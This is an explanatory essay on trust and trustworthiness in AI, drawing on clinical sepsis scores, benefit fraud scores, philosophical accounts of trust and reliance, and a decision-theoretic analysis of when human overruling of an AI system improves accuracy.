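# Trust and trustworthiness in AI: can people rationally rely on systems they cannot disagree with?

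## What is the difference between trusting an AI system and its being trustworthy?

Philosophers, psychologists, computer scientists and lawyers study when and why people trust AI systems, and whether the systems deserve that trust. Much of their interest is in cases where a system recommends or decides something and the people affected have little say, as when hospital software marks a patient as high risk or a bank's software turns down a loan. In 2021, researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, interviewed 21 of the agency's scientists and engineers who work on AI. *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues, 2021) reports that one of them found it hard to get people to trust a system that tells them what to do without giving them the choice to disagree.

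That is one developer's impression, and the study did not check it with users. Ways of challenging a system's output came up in only 8 of the 21 interviews. Still, the remark is plausible, and experimenters have tested a similar idea by letting people adjust an algorithm's forecasts. But the remark is about whether people trust a system, not whether they should. Software that lets users override it might still be wrong far more often than software that doesn't.

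### The basic terms

Trust is a person's attitude of counting on someone or something while exposed to harm if it fails. Trustworthiness consists of the properties of a system, and of the people who run it, that justify counting on it. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025), a survey of the philosophical literature, illustrates the difference with Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without a medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her, but she was not trustworthy. People can also distrust someone trustworthy, as when prejudice about race or gender leads a listener to doubt a truthful speaker. Philosophers dispute whether anyone can trust a machine in the full sense, which carries overtones of loyalty and betrayal, but the distinction between the attitude and the property holds either way.

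Trust, by definition, involves exposure to harm. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, by Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, adopts a definition from organisational psychology in which trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. The British philosopher Onora O'Neill made the converse point in her 2002 Reith Lectures, excerpted by the University of Cambridge, when she said that people don't need to trust where they have guarantees or proofs.

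The CSIRO remark could therefore mean that a chance to disagree raises people's trust in a system, or that it lowers the amount of trust they need, because a person who can stop a bad output has less to lose by using the system. Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, relay a similar argument about transparency: people who ask to see how a system works are asking for more control, and more control reduces the need for trust. Counting how many people use the system would not, alone, show which reading is right.

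Such an observer counts reliance, which means acting on a system's output, whatever one's attitude to it. (Some philosophers also use the word for a minimal kind of expectation, such as expecting a light bulb to work.) *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak link between reliance and trust. In the study, 300 people played staff in a university support office and judged whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI offered a prediction for every student and got 11 right. The correlation between the trust people reported afterwards and how often they had agreed with the AI was 0.25, so differences in reported trust accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in agreement. Participants who rated their own knowledge of the subject as low reported less trust than the others but followed the AI about as often. The correlation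 was weak partly because participants counted as agreeing even when they would have given the same answer without the AI. The stakes were imaginary, and a nurse with a real patient may behave differently, but usage figures still look like a poor measure of trust.

Calibrated trust is trust that matches the system's actual trustworthiness for the task at hand. Too much trust leads people to use a system where it is unsafe, and too little leads them to leave a good system unused. Trustworthiness varies with the task and the person the system is used on. Schlicker and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer classifier that is right 95 per cent of the time on light skin and 80 per cent on dark skin. If a light-skinned patient and a dark-skinned patient both require 90 per cent accuracy, the classifier is good enough only for the light-skinned patient.

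### Four combinations in one hospital tool

Trust and trustworthiness can each be present or absent, which gives four combinations, and a clinical risk score can illustrate all of them. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which early treatment saves lives, so many US hospitals run software that monitors patients' records and raises an alert when the risk looks high. Epic, an electronic records company, sells one such tool, the Epic Sepsis Model. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* describes its first version as a statistical formula that used demographic, radiology, laboratory and medication data.

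That first version illustrates trust in an untrustworthy system. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted it when Wong and colleagues compared its alerts with patients' outcomes. According to the summary in *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, the model detected 33 per cent of sepsis cases, and 12 per cent of its alerts were correct. Its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Adoption by hundreds of hospitals is evidence of reliance, not necessarily of trust, and individual clinicians may have had doubts. But anyone who was reassured by the absence of an alert was trusting a tool that missed two in three sepsis cases.

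The same model did better at some other sites and worse at others. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that its AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in external validations. At 0.47, the score ranks patients slightly worse than chance. If staff at a hospital with that result ignore the score, the system is neither trusted nor trustworthy, and their distrust is reasonable.

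The second version may be both trusted and trustworthy. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 inpatient encounters at four US health systems and reports an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, depending on the site. A clinician at the site where the score performed best has good grounds for using it to decide whom to see first. The study also found a great many alerts, most of them false, which is compatible with a high AUC when a condition is rare. Suppose that 20 patients in 1,000 develop sepsis, and that a score flags 80 per cent of them along with 10 per cent of everyone else. It raises 16 correct alerts and 98 false ones, so about one alert in seven is right. Calibrated trust in such a score means going to see the patient after an alert, but not starting treatment on the alert alone.

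The remaining combination is a trustworthy system that people don't trust. Suppose a ward moves from the first version to the second. Nurses who have spent years dismissing false alarms keep dismissing alerts, and now they miss patients whom the score has correctly flagged. The hospital could make them rely on the score by ordering them to respond to every alert, but it may not be able to make them trust it. The entry on trust in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that people cannot will themselves to trust without any evidence that the other party is trustworthy.

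### Well-placed trust

In her TEDx talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill calls the aim of having more trust "stupid", because a sensible person wants more trust in the trustworthy and less in the untrustworthy. Investors who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff had too much trust, while parents who refused the MMR vaccine, which she discusses in a 2009 lecture on auditing, had too little. A campaign that simply raised trust would have helped the parents but harmed the investors further. On her view, a hospital with sceptical nurses would therefore be pursuing the wrong goal if it campaigned for trust in its software.

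O'Neill also objects to opinion polls that ask whether people trust politicians or teachers. The natural reply is "To do what?", because people may trust a teacher to teach reading but not to drive the school bus. The question "Do clinicians trust sepsis alerts?" is too general in the same way. Alert systems in emergency departments have caught anywhere from 10 to 100 per cent of sepsis cases, so a single level of trust in all of them would be wrong for most.

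O'Neill asks instead for evidence of competence, honesty and reliability in the relevant matter. A risk score is competent if it separates sick patients from well ones in this hospital, and reliable if it keeps doing so next year and on the night shift. Honesty is harder to locate in software. It has to be a property of the people behind it, such as a vendor who publishes accuracy figures. Wong and colleagues found the first Epic model less accurate than earlier reports had suggested. Such a gap need not involve deceit, but a hospital can discover it only by checking, and health systems commonly install sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients.

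Good evidence of trustworthiness is hard to get for two reasons. O'Neill, in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, observes that untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness, since a fraud that anyone can spot fails. She adds that evidence helps only those who can use it. Consent forms that patients cannot understand protect the hospital from liability but give patients no basis for judgement. Simplifying evidence can also make it misleading, as she concedes about school league tables, which are easy to read because they rest on dubious assumptions. An AUC of 0.9 in a vendor's brochure has the same weakness, because it doesn't show how many false alarms a nurse will face.

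People can judge some evidence of trustworthiness without expertise. O'Neill trusts the shop where she buys socks because it takes them back without asking questions. By making itself vulnerable to its customers, the shop shows confidence in what it sells. An AI system that people can overrule or challenge may earn trust in a similar way, because those who run it have accepted that others will expose its mistakes. The CSIRO interviewee who made the opening remark also proposed using disagreement more directly, by recording each time users departed from the system's suggestion and looking at the results. Such a record is useful but incomplete. If a doctor treats a patient whom the score rated as safe and the patient stays well, the record doesn't show whether the treatment prevented sepsis or the patient would have stayed well anyway.

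### How people judge a system from cues

Most people never see a validation study, so they judge an AI system by cues. Schlicker and colleagues describe this process by adapting psychological models of how people judge one another's character. Nobody can observe a system's trustworthiness directly, so a person forms an impression from observable signs, such as a published accuracy figure, a company logo, the look of the interface or a colleague's opinion. For the impression to be accurate, the signs must be available and relevant, meaning that they vary with trustworthiness, and the person must notice them and weigh each one properly.

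The process can fail at any of these points. Nurses could see the first Epic model's false alarms, but they had no cue at the bedside to its worst fault, the cases it missed, because a missed case generates no alert. People can also weigh the evidence badly. Lay people's impressions appear to depend more on a few experiences of their own than on the results of large-scale tests. Developers of a clinical score at CSIRO found a similar problem among professionals. At an early meeting, no stakeholders asked how well the algorithm predicted, and they wanted instead to see the risk profiles behind the score. Such an explanation can help a clinician catch an error, but a weak model can provide one as easily as a strong model.

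Human-likeness is the clearest case of a misleading cue. It tends to raise trust, but Schlicker and colleagues point out that a designer can give any system a human manner, regardless of what it can do. The same reasoning applies to fluency. Among people, fluency in medical language is a fair sign of medical training, because it takes years to acquire and is hard to fake for long. A language model writes fluently and confidently about nearly everything, including what it gets wrong, so its fluency hardly helps a reader tell a right answer from a wrong one. Readers used to judging human speakers will probably still give it weight.

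Researchers in this literature have given little attention to people's ability to disagree with an AI system. Duenser and Douglas reviewed 172 papers that discuss trust alongside principles of AI ethics. Of these, 108 tied trust to transparency and explanation, often on the untested assumption that explaining a system builds trust in it. Eight tied trust to people's ability to contest the system's output.

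### Overruling, appeal and opt-out

An option to disagree is any means of stopping, changing or escaping a system's output. Sanderson and colleagues recommend that users be able to opt out of AI systems where possible and that they have an explicit way to disagree with a decision, as though the two were the same. These options are better kept separate, because different people have them and the options fail for different reasons.

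The power to overrule a system belongs to its operator, the person who works with its recommendations, such as a clinician or a caseworker. The operator replaces the system's output with another decision before the output takes effect. One CSIRO interviewee described a clinical system with a set procedure that let doctors send a patient on to the next stage of review even if the score had not flagged that patient as high risk. Operators can lose the power to overrule even when no one has withdrawn it. An interviewee who worked with drones noted that a human pilot must be able to disengage the automatic mode at any time, and asked what happens if the pilot flicks the switch and the system doesn't react. Another doubted whether clients could evaluate the system's output critically enough to contest it. A nurse on a busy ward with dozens of alerts to clear may lack the time to weigh any of them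 and click through them all.

Appeals are for the decision subject, the person about whom the system makes a decision or recommendation, and they come after the decision. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) gathers evidence of how appeal processes fail. Some US state governments that used algorithms failed to notify people of a decision, explained it inadequately or gave too little information about how to appeal. People could still go to court if they had the money and time and knew their rights. In a survey of 519 social media users, some reported that their platform had no review process. Many of the 230 who appealed a moderation decision had difficulties. Often there were no instructions, and some complained that they never got an answer.

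For a sepsis score, appeal is close to useless even when the appeal procedure works. A patient whom the score fails to flag receives no notice, because as far as the hospital knows nothing has happened, and sepsis progresses faster than any review. Appeal is better suited to slower decisions. Clinicians in the United States widely use a tool called NarxCare, which scores a patient's risk of misusing opioids. A patient who is refused pain relief because of that score has a decision to challenge and time to challenge it.

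Opting out means declining the system from the start and having the matter handled another way. Patients, job applicants and employees may want this option, although Duenser and Douglas note that people sometimes have to use technology at work from developers they do not trust. People must also know about a system to decline it, and patients may not know about software that scans every inpatient's record in the background. Opting out also requires an alternative, because if a hospital no longer screens by hand, a patient who declines the score goes unscreened.

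## Can an AI system be trusted at all, or only relied on?

A nurse who goes to see a patient because of a sepsis alert is relying on the software. Philosophers disagree about whether she can also trust it. Part of the dispute is about words, since in ordinary English people say they trust their bathroom scales and rely on their cardiologists. But the answer also affects whom a patient can blame. If trust is possible only between people, then a patient harmed by a wrong score has a grievance against a person, and someone has to identify that person.

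### Reliance plus a further factor

To rely on something, in the philosophers' stricter sense, is to act on the supposition that it will do a certain thing, as when a commuter relies on the bus to come at eight. Most philosophers think trust is reliance plus a further factor, but they disagree about what that factor is.

Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), proposed that trusting people, unlike merely relying on them, means counting on their goodwill. She imagines a local shop where someone has deliberately poisoned the food. Customers with nowhere else to go still buy there, and they may rely on new security guards to frighten off poisoners. They now rely on the poisoners' fear, where they used to trust in people's goodwill. Baier distinguishes trust from reliance by how people could fittingly react to being let down. Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours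 used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them in the way a friend who passes on a secret betrays the person who confided it.

Karen Jones also makes goodwill central to trust. On her account, a person who trusts expects the other to be moved by the thought that someone is counting on them. Richard Holton's counterexample to goodwill accounts is the confidence trickster, who relies on the victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Goodwill may not be necessary either. Ferrario (2025) points out in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that colleagues can trust one another because of their competence, with little regard to affection or morals.

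Katherine Hawley's account of trust is based on commitment rather than goodwill. To trust people to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. To distrust them is to believe that they have the commitment but not rely on them to meet it. This explains why patients neither trust nor distrust their doctor to repair their car, because the doctor has made no commitment to do so. It also explains why Kant's neighbours could rely on his regular walks to tell the time without trusting him to keep to his schedule, since he had never promised them that he would.

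Russell Hardin holds that trust adds to reliance a belief that the other party has reason to take one's interests into account, typically because they want the relationship to continue. A shopkeeper who needs regular customers has such a reason. Baier would say that customers who count only on the shopkeeper's concern for profit are relying on the shopkeeper, not trusting them. Her test supports her view here, because a customer who has merely misjudged a shopkeeper's incentives seems to have made a mistake rather than suffered a betrayal.

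Baier's test, which ties trust to the possibility of betrayal, is open to challenge. In *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, Viehoff (2023) describes trusting a student to attend an online office hour. If the student doesn't turn up, slight annoyance is fitting, and "betrayal" is far too strong a word. A violinist whose bow fails during a concert, however, feels something worse than disappointment. Viehoff concludes that broken trust essentially involves an unexpected reversal, which a machine can cause as well as a person. That condition seems too weak, because Kant's neighbours, who merely relied on his regular walks, would also have been surprised if he had missed one. The student, unlike the bow, owed something, however small, to the person let down. A modest form of Baier's test therefore survives, in which broken trust gives a person a complaint against whoever broke it.

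### Is trust in AI a category mistake?

Mark Ryan argues that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. According to Durán and Pozzi, he considers three kinds of account of trust. AI lacks the motives that goodwill accounts require, and it cannot bear the moral responsibility that obligation accounts require. It can satisfy accounts that treat trust as a calculation about likely performance, but Ryan thinks these describe only reliance. He would replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI". Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group behind the European Commission's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, called the document's guiding idea "conceptual nonsense".

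This claim goes further than saying that AI is untrustworthy. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, compare the supposed mistake of calling AI trustworthy to ascribing colours to numbers. On Ryan's view, the first Epic sepsis model was unreliable, but calling it untrustworthy would make no more sense than calling it trustworthy.

The argument assumes that trust between people sets the standard for all trust. Al (2023) defends that assumption in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*. The restriction to humans can look arbitrary, because people report trusting AI and also trust animals and institutions. Al replies that trust helps people cope with their vulnerability to others, and that for this purpose it matters whether the trusted party can respond to being trusted. A colleague who learns that someone is counting on her, for instance,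 has a new reason to do what is expected. Al argues that animals and institutions could respond to trust but narrow AI systems cannot. A sepsis score is the same whether or not the nurse depends on it.

Al's argument is convincing for sepsis scores but less clearly so for chatbots. A language model may well answer differently when a user writes that a lot depends on the answer. Perhaps this is only a different input producing a different output, and nothing like being moved by someone's trust, but an argument about narrow systems does not show that.

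Some philosophers reply to Ryan that AI has a minimal kind of agency. Starke and colleagues cite the Berlin key, which cannot be taken out of the lock until the door is locked. The key helps to make people lock up, so in a weak sense it is an agent, and an AI system could be one too. Durán and Pozzi doubt that such weak agency can support responsibility, and they seem right, since nobody would have a complaint against the key if someone broke in anyway.

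Ryan and Al also object on practical grounds that talk of trusting AI misleads people about what it can do and lets companies avoid responsibility when it fails. This objection could hold even if trusting a machine made sense. Viehoff thinks critics exaggerate the confusion, and cites evidence that people willing to rate AI agents for trustworthiness are no more likely to hold them fully morally responsible.

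### Trusting the people behind the system

If the software is not a proper object of trust, its makers and users may be. Margit Sutrop argues that when people speak of trusting AI, they mean trusting the individuals and institutions that develop, deploy and use it. This proposal fits Baier's test well, because a patient can have a complaint against a vendor or a hospital. Baier counted firms and nations among the parties people can trust.

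Durán and Pozzi object that developers cannot always foresee what a system that learns will do, so they are not straightforwardly responsible for its errors. But trust doesn't usually require the trusted party to foresee everything. Baier trusts a plumber to clear her drains without listing the methods he may use, and leaves him to deal with what he finds. A vendor can likewise commit to testing a score at each hospital and withdrawing it if it performs badly, without predicting any particular error. A harmed patient will have more trouble finding out who is responsible, and may have trusted everyone involved without knowing they existed. One company wrote the software, somebody at the hospital chose the threshold for an alert, and somebody else decided to install it.

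Philip Nickel tries to include the system itself in his account of trust. He defines trusting something as being disposed to give it discretion over a matter of value, while expecting both that it will do its job and that it ought to. For example, a doctor might let a tool estimate which patients will need intensive care after surgery. She expects the tool to work as it should, but its designers have the moral obligation to make it work, and she trusts them "through" the application.

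This might simply be trust in the designers. Viehoff argues that if a phone's owner feels betrayed by the engineer, the owner trusted the engineer and not the phone. That seems correct for the moral part of Nickel's account. The idea of discretion is still useful because it shows how much someone has handed over. A doctor who uses a score as a suggestion for whom to see first has handed over less than one who lets it determine who goes home. Discretion also has limits. Baier's example is a babysitter who, with the best intentions, exceeds what the parents entrusted to her by painting the nursery purple.

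### Trust as not checking

Other accounts do not require the trusted party to have motives or obligations. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, holds that to trust something, in one sense of the word, is to stop questioning whether it will do its job. A climber who trusts a rope in this sense stops wondering whether it will hold. Ferrario and colleagues had earlier described a similar "simple trust". For example, a doctor tries out a diagnostic system, forms a view of its accuracy, and begins to trust it when she stops gathering evidence and just uses it.

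Durán and Pozzi ask why relying on something should require constant monitoring. People rely on light bulbs without checking them, and nothing seems to change when the checking stops. Viehoff points out that accounts that define trust as reliance without monitoring have an odd consequence, which is that Kant's neighbours did trust him if they used him as a clock without thinking about it. These accounts also have trouble explaining how a parent may trust a teenager to be home by midnight and still look at the clock.

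Ferrario's 2025 paper treats trust as a quantity that every case of reliance has. Trust is higher when the user puts less effort into monitoring the system, or is more confident of success and so expects to gain more. The paper's example is Bob, a lung specialist who uses an AI system to read X-rays for signs of COVID-19. Bob follows the system when it is right and overrides it when it is wrong, but he consults its documentation, asks colleagues for second opinions and has an engineer build him a special interface. His colleagues get equally good results with much less effort, so they trust the system more than he does and their reliance is more efficient.

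The main attraction of Ferrario's account is that researchers can measure checking time and confidence more easily than a sense of betrayal. But if all reliance involves some trust, then so does buying food from the shop with the poisoner, and Baier's contrast between trust and mere reliance becomes a matter of degree. Someone who doesn't check may be confident, but she may also be too busy or have no access to the data. Only confidence looks like trust, so the account depends mostly on its measure of confidence to tell these cases apart.

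Not checking can also be unwise. *Caveat Usor*, a paper on vigilance towards AI, accepts trust in Nguyen's sense, as an unquestioning attitude, but holds that it should never be blind. Users should be disposed to start questioning again when a system shows signs of malfunction, though they need not look for them. This is good advice for a climber, who can change her rope. But a clerk who is not allowed to depart from a system's output has to keep using the system even after she starts to question it.

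### Trust in AI as a separate notion

Zanotti and colleagues ask what the notion of trustworthy AI is useful for, and answer that reliability leaves out too much. A skin-cancer classifier that is accurate overall may still perform poorly for dark-skinned patients, or give no indication of how it reached a diagnosis. Durán and Pozzi give the starker example of a neural network that reportedly identified criminals from their facial features with about 95 per cent accuracy. Even if the figure were right, a judge who sentenced people on the basis of their facial features would do them a grave injustice.

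Zanotti and colleagues propose two notions of trust, one for people and one for AI. In both, the person who trusts is vulnerable, and the trusted party must be more than reliable. Trust between people may also involve goodwill or moral obligation, while trust in AI also involves ethically relevant features of the system and its use, such as fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy.

Zanotti and colleagues' account avoids the category mistake, since software can be unfair without having motives. But it mainly covers trustworthiness and explains little about the state of mind of someone who trusts. It also builds a controversial assumption into the definition. Its ethical features come from the European guidelines, which require that people interacting with AI keep full and effective self-determination. A system that its users cannot overrule therefore counts as less trustworthy,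 whether or not anyone has checked what happens when users can overrule it. A hospital could make its system score better on this criterion by adding an override button, even if clinicians mostly used it to cancel correct alerts.

### Distrusting a machine

Viehoff has a different reason for keeping the language of trust. If trusting a system makes no sense, neither does distrusting it. People can then only decline to rely on it, and some cannot do even that. Viehoff is concerned with people who are more or less forced to use hard-to-understand technology imposed by large companies. They benefit from being able to express suspicion and resentment. An official could conveniently dismiss their complaints by telling them that distrusting software is a conceptual error.

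Distrust can also influence designers. Philosophers call it therapeutic trust when someone trusts a person who hasn't yet earned it, in the hope that they will live up to it. Viehoff suggests that openly distrusting a technology might work similarly, by showing its makers that people will hold it to a higher standard than merely functioning.

Sutrop and Al answer that people can distrust the company. That is probably better where the company is known and can be held to account, because resenting the software may not affect its owner. Viehoff's argument is stronger where outsiders cannot tell who is at fault. A claimant may know only that the benefit system has been wrong about her twice, and "I don't trust that system" is then the most accurate thing she can say. Viehoff admits that the balance between helping people to distrust and encouraging misplaced trust is partly empirical, and leans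 towards a moderate account such as Nickel's, which allows trust in machines but retains moral expectations.

### Does trust have to be free?

The claimant did not choose to depend on the benefit system. According to *The Practical Rationality of Trust*, someone who is forced to depend on another, and would not do so given the choice, is merely relying on them. The paper contrasts this with Holton's example of a shopkeeper who learns that a new employee has just been convicted of petty theft and must decide whether to trust him with the till. The shopkeeper could refuse, and it seems he can really decide to trust the man.

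Baier doubts that people can trust by deciding to. Most adults who are told "Trust me!" either trust the speaker already or want to know why they should. She also denies that trust has to begin with a choice. Infants normally trust their parents, though they cannot choose other parents and are in their parents' power whether or not they trust them. Baier argues that for most of history women, too, did not freely choose the relationships their lives depended on, and had to trust or distrust the people they found themselves with. She thinks moral philosophers overlooked such cases because they took contracts between equals as their model.

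These views conflict less than they seem to, although Holton and Baier do disagree about whether the shopkeeper can trust at will. The passage on forced dependence concerns people who would refuse if they could, which is hardly the infant's situation. Baier agrees that people with no alternative can rely without trusting, like the customers of the poisoned shop. So people who have no alternative can still trust, unless they are unwilling to depend. Baier's later lectures, *Trust*, connect trust with a willingness to remain in another's power that distrustful people lack. A hospital that orders its nurses to respond to every alert cannot order them to have that willingness.

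Suppose two caseworkers must apply a fraud score to every benefit claim and may not change the result. The first thinks the score is often wrong, and reworks claims in her own time to see how often. The second thinks the score is good, would use it even if it were optional, and never questions it. Both comply every time, so the agency's records show no difference between them.

For Nguyen, the second caseworker trusts the score and the first does not. Ferrario would say that the second trusts it more. Nickel can agree that the second trusts it, because he defines trust by the discretion a person is disposed to give. The agency gave the score its discretion, but she would have given it willingly. For Ryan and Al, neither woman trusts the score, though the second may trust the agency that chose it. If the score turns out to be badly flawed, the second can feel betrayed by the agency, while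 the first may be angry but expected no better.

The first caseworker is hard to fit into Hawley's account. The caseworker believes that the agency has a commitment to use an accurate score and is failing to meet it, which looks like plain distrust. Yet Hawley defines distrust as not relying, and the caseworker acts on the score every day. Viehoff notes that on this definition a person probably cannot distrust and rely at once. Hawley could answer that the caseworker acts on the supposition that she will lose her job if she ignores the score, not that the score is right. In the philosophers' strict sense, then, she may be following the score without relying on it to be accurate.

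On Hardin's account, compulsion can also remove the reason for trust, because a supplier has less incentive to treat people well when they cannot leave. The vendor wants to keep the agency's custom, so it has a reason to please the agency's managers. It has much less reason to consider the caseworkers, who cannot stop using the score, or the claimants, who cannot take their claims elsewhere. Caseworkers and claimants would need some other ground for trust, such as a regulator who penalises errors.

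When people have no choice about relying on a system, how much they check it also doesn't show whether they trust it. Claimants who never see the score cannot monitor it, and Viehoff observes that distrustful people who are unable to check often feel anxious instead. In Ferrario's example, by contrast, Bob's hospital requires him to run a set series of checks. Bob may come to trust the system more as his confidence grows, but he still does at least the required checks.

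Baier argues that to judge whether unchosen trust is good, we have to look at how much power each side has, both inside and outside the relationship. A child's trust in its parents is very unequal, but the parents are vulnerable too, and the child's power over them grows. Trust in God is different, because believers cannot injure God. A claimant's position is closer to the believer's, since a wrong score can leave her unable to pay the rent, while her complaint may have no effect on the agency. Baier also suggests that proper trust should survive both parties becoming aware of it. The second caseworker has never considered that she trusts the score, so neither she nor the agency knows whether her trust would survive if she did.

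## When is it rational to rely on a system you cannot overrule?

When an agency requires its caseworkers to apply a fraud score to every claim, it decides for them that they will rely on the score. Claimants have even less say. Whether it is rational to rely on the score is therefore a different question for each of these parties. The agency has to decide, as a matter of policy, whether to use a score that caseworkers may not overrule. A caseworker who could overrule it would have to decide on each claim whether to follow it. A claimant who can neither overrule the score nor opt out has no decision to make about relying on it, but she still has to work out what to believe and how to protect herself.

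A claimant who cannot overrule a score can still be rational or irrational in what she believes about it and how she prepares for its errors. Suppose the score wrongly stops 1 per cent of honest claims each month. If the errors are independent from month to month, an honest claimant has an 11 per cent chance of losing at least one payment in a year. It makes sense for her to keep copies of her documents and save some money if she can. She would be wrong to infer that the score must be accurate because the agency makes everyone use it, or that it must be worthless because she had no say in its use.

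### When overruling pays

The agency's choice depends partly on arithmetic. Take a task with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a claim is fraudulent. With only two answers, overruling a wrong output always produces the right one, and overruling a correct output always produces a wrong one. Let *a* be the system's accuracy, the share of its outputs that are correct. Let *h* be the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that the human overrules, and *f* the false-overruling rate, the share of correct outputs that the human overrules. The decisions that end up right are the correct outputs that the human leaves alone plus the wrong outputs that the human catches:

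joint accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*h*

The system alone would score *a*. Subtracting *a* from the joint accuracy leaves (1 − *a*)*h* − *af*, so overruling helps only if

*h*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

The right-hand side is the odds that an output is correct: 9 to 1 for a system that is 90 per cent accurate, and 99 to 1 at 99 per cent. The left-hand side is a ratio that measures how well the human tells wrong outputs from correct ones. Someone who overruled at random would have a ratio of 1 and would worsen the results of any system that is right more than half the time.

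Suppose an operator catches half of a system's errors (*h* = 0.50) and overrules 3 per cent of its correct outputs (*f* = 0.03), a ratio of about 17. She improves accuracy if the system is less than 94.3 per cent accurate and reduces it if the system is more accurate than that. With a system that is 90 per cent accurate, she fixes 50 of the 100 errors in 1,000 cases and spoils 27 correct outputs, so accuracy rises to 92.3 per cent. With a system that is 99 per cent accurate, she fixes 5 of the 10 errors and spoils about 30 correct outputs, so accuracy falls to 96.5 per cent. Her skill is the same in both cases, but with the better system about six in seven of her overrulings are mistakes.

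The calculation keeps *h* and *f* fixed as the system improves, which probably overestimates how well the operator overrules it. The errors that remain in a very accurate system may be hard to spot, and people who rarely see an error may stop looking. Experiments are needed to measure how well people overrule systems in practice.

Accuracy also counts all wrong decisions equally, however much harm they do. Suppose a system recommends which patients can go home. Its errors mostly send home people who are still ill, while the doctor's mistaken overrulings mostly keep healthy people in for another night. Overruling then does more good than harm if a missed error is more than *af*/((1 − *a*)*h*) times as bad as a wrong overruling. For the 99 per cent system and the operator above, this threshold is about six. A hospital that considers an unsafe discharge ten times as bad as a needless night should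 therefore let its doctors overrule the system, even though they make the decisions less accurate. But if a wrong overruling is more than about twice as bad as a missed error, the same operator does net harm even with the 90 per cent system.

### Comparing the model with a published measure

An operator who weighed her evidence perfectly could never lose by having the power to overrule an AI, because she would overrule it only when the odds favoured doing so. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses this ideal as a benchmark. It defines reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI's answer when it differs from the one she gave before seeing it. The baseline is the score from always following the AI or always following the human, whichever is higher. The benchmark is the score of a perfectly rational decision-maker who sees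 the case and both answers and then picks one, so it can't fall below the baseline.

The inequality compares the operator and system together only with the system on its own. Comparing them with the baseline, the operator working without any system, is a stricter test. If the operator would have been right 95 per cent of the time alone, a pair that is right 92.3 per cent of the time fails that test.

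Guo and colleagues also divide the shortfall from the benchmark into two losses. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. The operator with the 90 per cent system has both. She overrules 77 outputs in 1,000. An all-knowing operator with exactly 77 overrulings would spend them all on wrong outputs and reach 97.7 per cent. Of the 7.7 percentage points between the real operator and perfection, then, 2.3 come from overruling too seldom and 5.4 from picking the wrong cases. (The rational decision-maker in the published measure isn't all-knowing, so the total gap would be smaller.)

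The distinction changes how we interpret some experiments. Bansal and colleagues had people answer questions from a law school admission test with the help of an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Together they did better than either alone. Adding explanations of the AI's answers brought no further improvement, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis found that people did follow the AI too often, but that this accounted for little of the loss. Most of it came from following the AI on the wrong questions. The inequality has the same implication, because telling people to be more sceptical is likely to raise *h* and *f* together, which doesn't improve the ratio between them.

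In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better at this than they were that even the rational benchmark was barely more accurate than always following the AI. An organisation that knows it has such a system loses very little accuracy by forbidding people to overrule it.

### How could a user know the accuracy?

Usually nobody knows *a*. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that measuring performance requires the right answers, which people don't have when they decide. If they did, they wouldn't need the AI. At best, a user has a record of past cases.

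An error-free record only puts an upper limit on a system's likely error rate, and that limit depends on the number of cases. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the "rule of three", which the statistician Hanley published in 1983. If none of *n* patients suffered some event, we can be 95 per cent confident that the chance of the event is at most 3/*n*. The same reasoning applies to a system's errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after 300 cases without an error, we can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 1 per cent, because a system with a higher rate would produce such a record less than one time in twenty. Lowering the limit to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 error-free cases.

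The length of the record a user needs depends on the decision. The operator above stops being useful once the system's error rate drops below 5.7 per cent, and about 50 cases without an error are enough to show that the rate is that low. But if a missed error is 20 times as bad as a wrong overruling, she remains useful until the rate drops below 0.3 per cent, which takes about 1,000 cases without an error to show.

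Assuming the highest error rate consistent with a system's record can backfire when that figure goes into a further calculation, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. After 300 cases without an error, this cautious assumption puts the odds that an output is correct at 99 to 1. A Bayesian who began by considering every error rate equally likely would expect an error rate of about 0.33 per cent, or odds of about 300 to 1. An operator who used the cautious figure would overrule the system too readily and spoil more correct outputs than necessary. But the Bayesian estimate depends on the starting assumption, and another standard one gives half that error rate. Winkler and colleagues therefore recommend using whatever else one knows, such as how similar systems have performed.

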